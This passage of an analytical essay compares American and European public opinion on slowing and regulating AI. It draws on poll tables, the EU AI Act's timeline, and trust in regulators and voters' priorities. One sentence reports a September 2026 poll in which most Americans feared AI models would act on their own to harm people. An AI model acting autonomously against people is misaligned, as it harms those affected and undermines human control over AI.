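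Dessewffy also infers the contrast between restraint and guardrails from the shares of people who call AI's effects negative and who take no side, assuming that each group wants the policy that seems to fit its opinion. To test this, a pollster would have to ask both Americans and Europeans whether they want AI's development stopped, slowed, regulated without being slowed, or left alone.

### Slower, but not stopped

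CBS News reports that in a September 2026 poll, most Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The poll is the best American evidence that people want rules rather than bans, but slowing AI is not the same as regulating it. A government could slow development by limiting computing power yet write few rules about how companies use AI, or it could write many such rules without slowing development.

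Two polls with random samples asked Americans about the pace of AI development. The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The September figures come from a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

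| AI is developing | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| At about the right pace | 19% | 27% |
| Too slowly | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | none reported |

The share who answered "too fast" hardly differed between the two surveys, despite September's alarming news and the different answer options. People who were unsure in Pew's survey seem to resemble those who chose "about right" or "too slow" in the later one, so this result depends less on the wording than the share of Americans who say AI is harmful does.

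The wish for a slower pace dates back to at least 2023. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest by an American group that campaigns for regulation, cites an August 2023 poll in which 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI's development. The poll was taken before most of the layoffs that employers have blamed on AI, and before opposition to data centres became widespread.

About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Democrats and Republicans agreed on human control and workers, but about three-quarters of Democrats said AI is developing too fast, compared with half of Republicans. That gap is wider than most of the party gaps on AI's overall harm,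 possibly because Republicans care more about competing with China.

The phrase "not bans" also describes opinion on AI better than opinion on data centres, since most Americans would refuse one near their home.

### Regulation in twelve countries

YouGov asked almost 25,000 people in 12 countries on both sides of the Atlantic whether they cared more about "effective regulations" from governments, even if those slowed progress in AI, or freedom to develop technologies like AI, even if that meant looser rules for the industry. Most people in every country chose regulation.

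The table covers the countries for which the paper gives both percentages. The fourth column is the remainder, and the last column repeats the net scores for AI's impact on society.

| Country | Regulate | Develop freely | Neither answer | Net score, impact on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 8% | 14% | −23 |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | 14% | −10 |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 11% | +20 |
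| United States | 71% | 14% | 15% | −23 |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 22% | −5 |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 25% | +17 |

These figures support Dessewffy's claim that publics on both sides of the Atlantic want rules, but not his distinction between Americans who want restraint and continental Europeans who want only guardrails. If that distinction held, Spaniards should have been more reluctant than Americans to accept slower development. About the same share of each put regulation ahead of speed, even though Spaniards were far more positive about AI's impact. Germans were more negative than Spaniards about AI, yet 14 points less likely to choose regulation.

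Germany fits his description better than Spain does. More than a fifth of Germans chose neither answer. Among people who chose one, 76 per cent of Germans and 84 per cent of Americans wanted regulation, a gap of eight points, compared with 12 in the full sample.

YouGov's wording probably raised support for regulation everywhere, because few people would object to rules that are "effective". The question also didn't offer a ban as an option, and people who would accept slower development in exchange for regulation may not actually want development to slow. A Briton who wants to halt AI and a Spaniard who wants clearer labels on chatbots would probably both have chosen regulation.

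In a second question, YouGov asked people outside the United States whether their authorities should enforce rules on large technology companies at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, or ease off to improve relations with him. Respondents preferred enforcement by 75 per cent to 9 in Britain, 64 to 11 in Germany and 53 to 17 in France. The margin was narrowest in Romania, at 43 to 29. Trump's unpopularity in Europe must explain part of this preference.

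Other European evidence points the same way but is harder to interpret. Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) reports on a survey in six EU countries. Distrust of companies may increase demand for rules, but it doesn't show that people want them. *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, covers an older survey of more than 13,000 people in eleven countries, in which 91 per cent of Europeans and Americans agreed that AI requires careful management. Almost anyone can agree with that, whether they build AI systems or want to ban them.

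### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes it as largely defining levels of risk and making developers disclose information. The Act has prohibited a few practices, such as social scoring, since February 2025, and has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. The Commission now stresses growth more than control. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, counted 62 mentions of innovation in the Commission's 25-page AI Continent Action Plan, in which the Commission also suggests simplifying the Act. By December 2026 the EU was considering a change to its data protection law that would confirm companies'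 right to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Euronews says Meta already claims this right.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, call the federal approach piecemeal and voluntary, and as of December 2026 it still relies heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request. Some states have gone further. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Ortutay and Sanders report that he opposes slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage.

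Survey evidence suggests that differences in public opinion do not explain why these laws differ. *How Wide is the Atlantic* (Charumbira, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about AI in the military and in policing. Germans and Americans gave broadly similar answers, although people often suppose that Germans are more fearful. YouGov's results are stronger evidence, since Americans were more likely than Germans to choose regulation but have much less of it.

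### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The medians were 53 per cent for the EU, 37 for the United States and 27 for China (Pew Research Center, 2025). In the nine EU countries surveyed, the median for the EU was 54 per cent, so Europeans had only slightly more confidence in the EU than people elsewhere did. Many of them did not trust the body responsible for the AI Act. Supporters of populist parties were less likely than other Europeans to trust the EU on AI, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site.

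Trust in one's own country to regulate AI varied much more. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Corichi and Fagan, 2025) gives a median of 55 per cent. About two-thirds or more of people in Germany and the Netherlands trusted their own country, compared with 44 per cent of Americans and 22 per cent of Greeks.

The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports median trust of 43 per cent for China, 35 for the United States and 34 for the EU. These medians cover only seven middle-income countries, among them Pakistan, Bangladesh and Malaysia, so they cannot be compared with the 2025 medians. They do not show that the EU's reputation has collapsed, or whether Europeans changed their minds.

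Americans seem to have lost a little trust in their government's ability to regulate AI. In 2025, 47 per cent did not trust their country to do it. In a Pew survey of February 2026, 67 per cent distrusted the government to do it, and 59 per cent distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly, as The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports. Most of the 20-point difference in distrust of government probably comes from the question's wording. In 2024 roughly 62 per cent of Americans, averaging the two parties, already had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, so the real increase in distrust was more like five points. "The government" may call particular politicians to mind in a way that "your country" does not.

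### Are Europeans calmer because they expect protection?

Europeans may worry less than Americans about AI because they expect somebody to control it. Pew's 2025 country-level results fit this idea quite well. Germans trusted their country to regulate AI and were the least concerned of the ten European populations surveyed, while trust was low and concern was high in Greece and Italy.

Germans were about 45 points more trusting than Greeks and 18 points less concerned, a difference of 0.4 points of concern for each point of trust. Germans were also about 23 points more trusting than Americans, so at the same rate, trust would account for roughly nine of the 21 points separating those two countries on concern. This estimate probably overstates the role of trust, because it assumes that trust caused the entire difference in concern between Germany and Greece.

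Differences between the American parties fit poorly with the theory that trust in regulation reduces concern about AI. In 2025 Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI. If each point of trust reduced concern by 0.4 points, Republicans should have been about seven points less concerned, but the actual difference was one point. Changes over time fit the theory better. Republicans have become less worried about AI since 2023 and more confident in the government's ability to regulate it since 2024, while Democrats have moved the other way on both. However, supporters of a new president tend to feel better about many things, so a change of president could have moved both answers without either affecting the other.

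Greeks may distrust their government in general, not only on AI. People who expect little from their government on taxes or hospitals will probably expect little from it on AI, and they may be anxious for the same reasons.

A pollster could get better evidence by describing the AI Act's protections to a randomly chosen half of a European sample, then asking everyone how concerned they are. With about 1,400 people in each half, this experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in concern from 35 to 30 per cent. The theory would gain further support if concern fell only among people who trusted the authorities to enforce the Act. Another test would compare German-speaking Switzerland, which is outside the EU, with neighbouring parts of Germany and Austria. People in these areas share a language and much of their media, but the AI Act does not protect them equally.

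### How much do voters care?

Large majorities for regulation may mean little if people rarely think about the subject. Respondents tend to say yes when asked whether something is important, and they can call any number of things important. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77 per cent of American voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. That figure does not show whether they would put it above prices, health care or immigration.

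Some poll questions also include an argument for only one side. Public Citizen reports that 76 per cent of voters prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". Voters heard no reason to oppose regulation and nothing about the candidates' other policies, which made the choice easy.

People still support regulation when pollsters mention a drawback. YouGov's respondents chose regulation even if it slowed AI down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, 80 per cent of American voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found more worry about too little regulation than too much in all 50 American states. But slower progress is a rather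 abstract drawback, and pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would accept a higher subscription price or the loss of a feature they use every week.

Evidence on how voters rank AI is scarce and mixed. Few European voters in Mandate's August 2025 survey made technological leadership an economic priority, though people who don't prioritize leadership may still want rules. But in Public First's survey, more than a third of people named AI development among their main worries. Neither question measured what would decide a vote.

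An issue can also affect elections even if few people make it a priority. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 per cent of voters in a district would choose a candidate because of AI, and that they split in the proportions Public Citizen reports, 76 to 24. The candidate who favours regulation would gain a net 2.6 points, enough to win a close race. Dessewffy means this when he says that AI cannot build a coalition but can lose one, though he doesn't estimate how many voters would choose this way.

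American voters may give AI a low priority partly because they see little difference between the parties on the issue, which leaves those who want AI regulated with no obvious way to vote for it. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten respondents trusted neither party to handle AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle it better. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, sees "real potential rewards" for whichever party convinces the public that it has the right approach.
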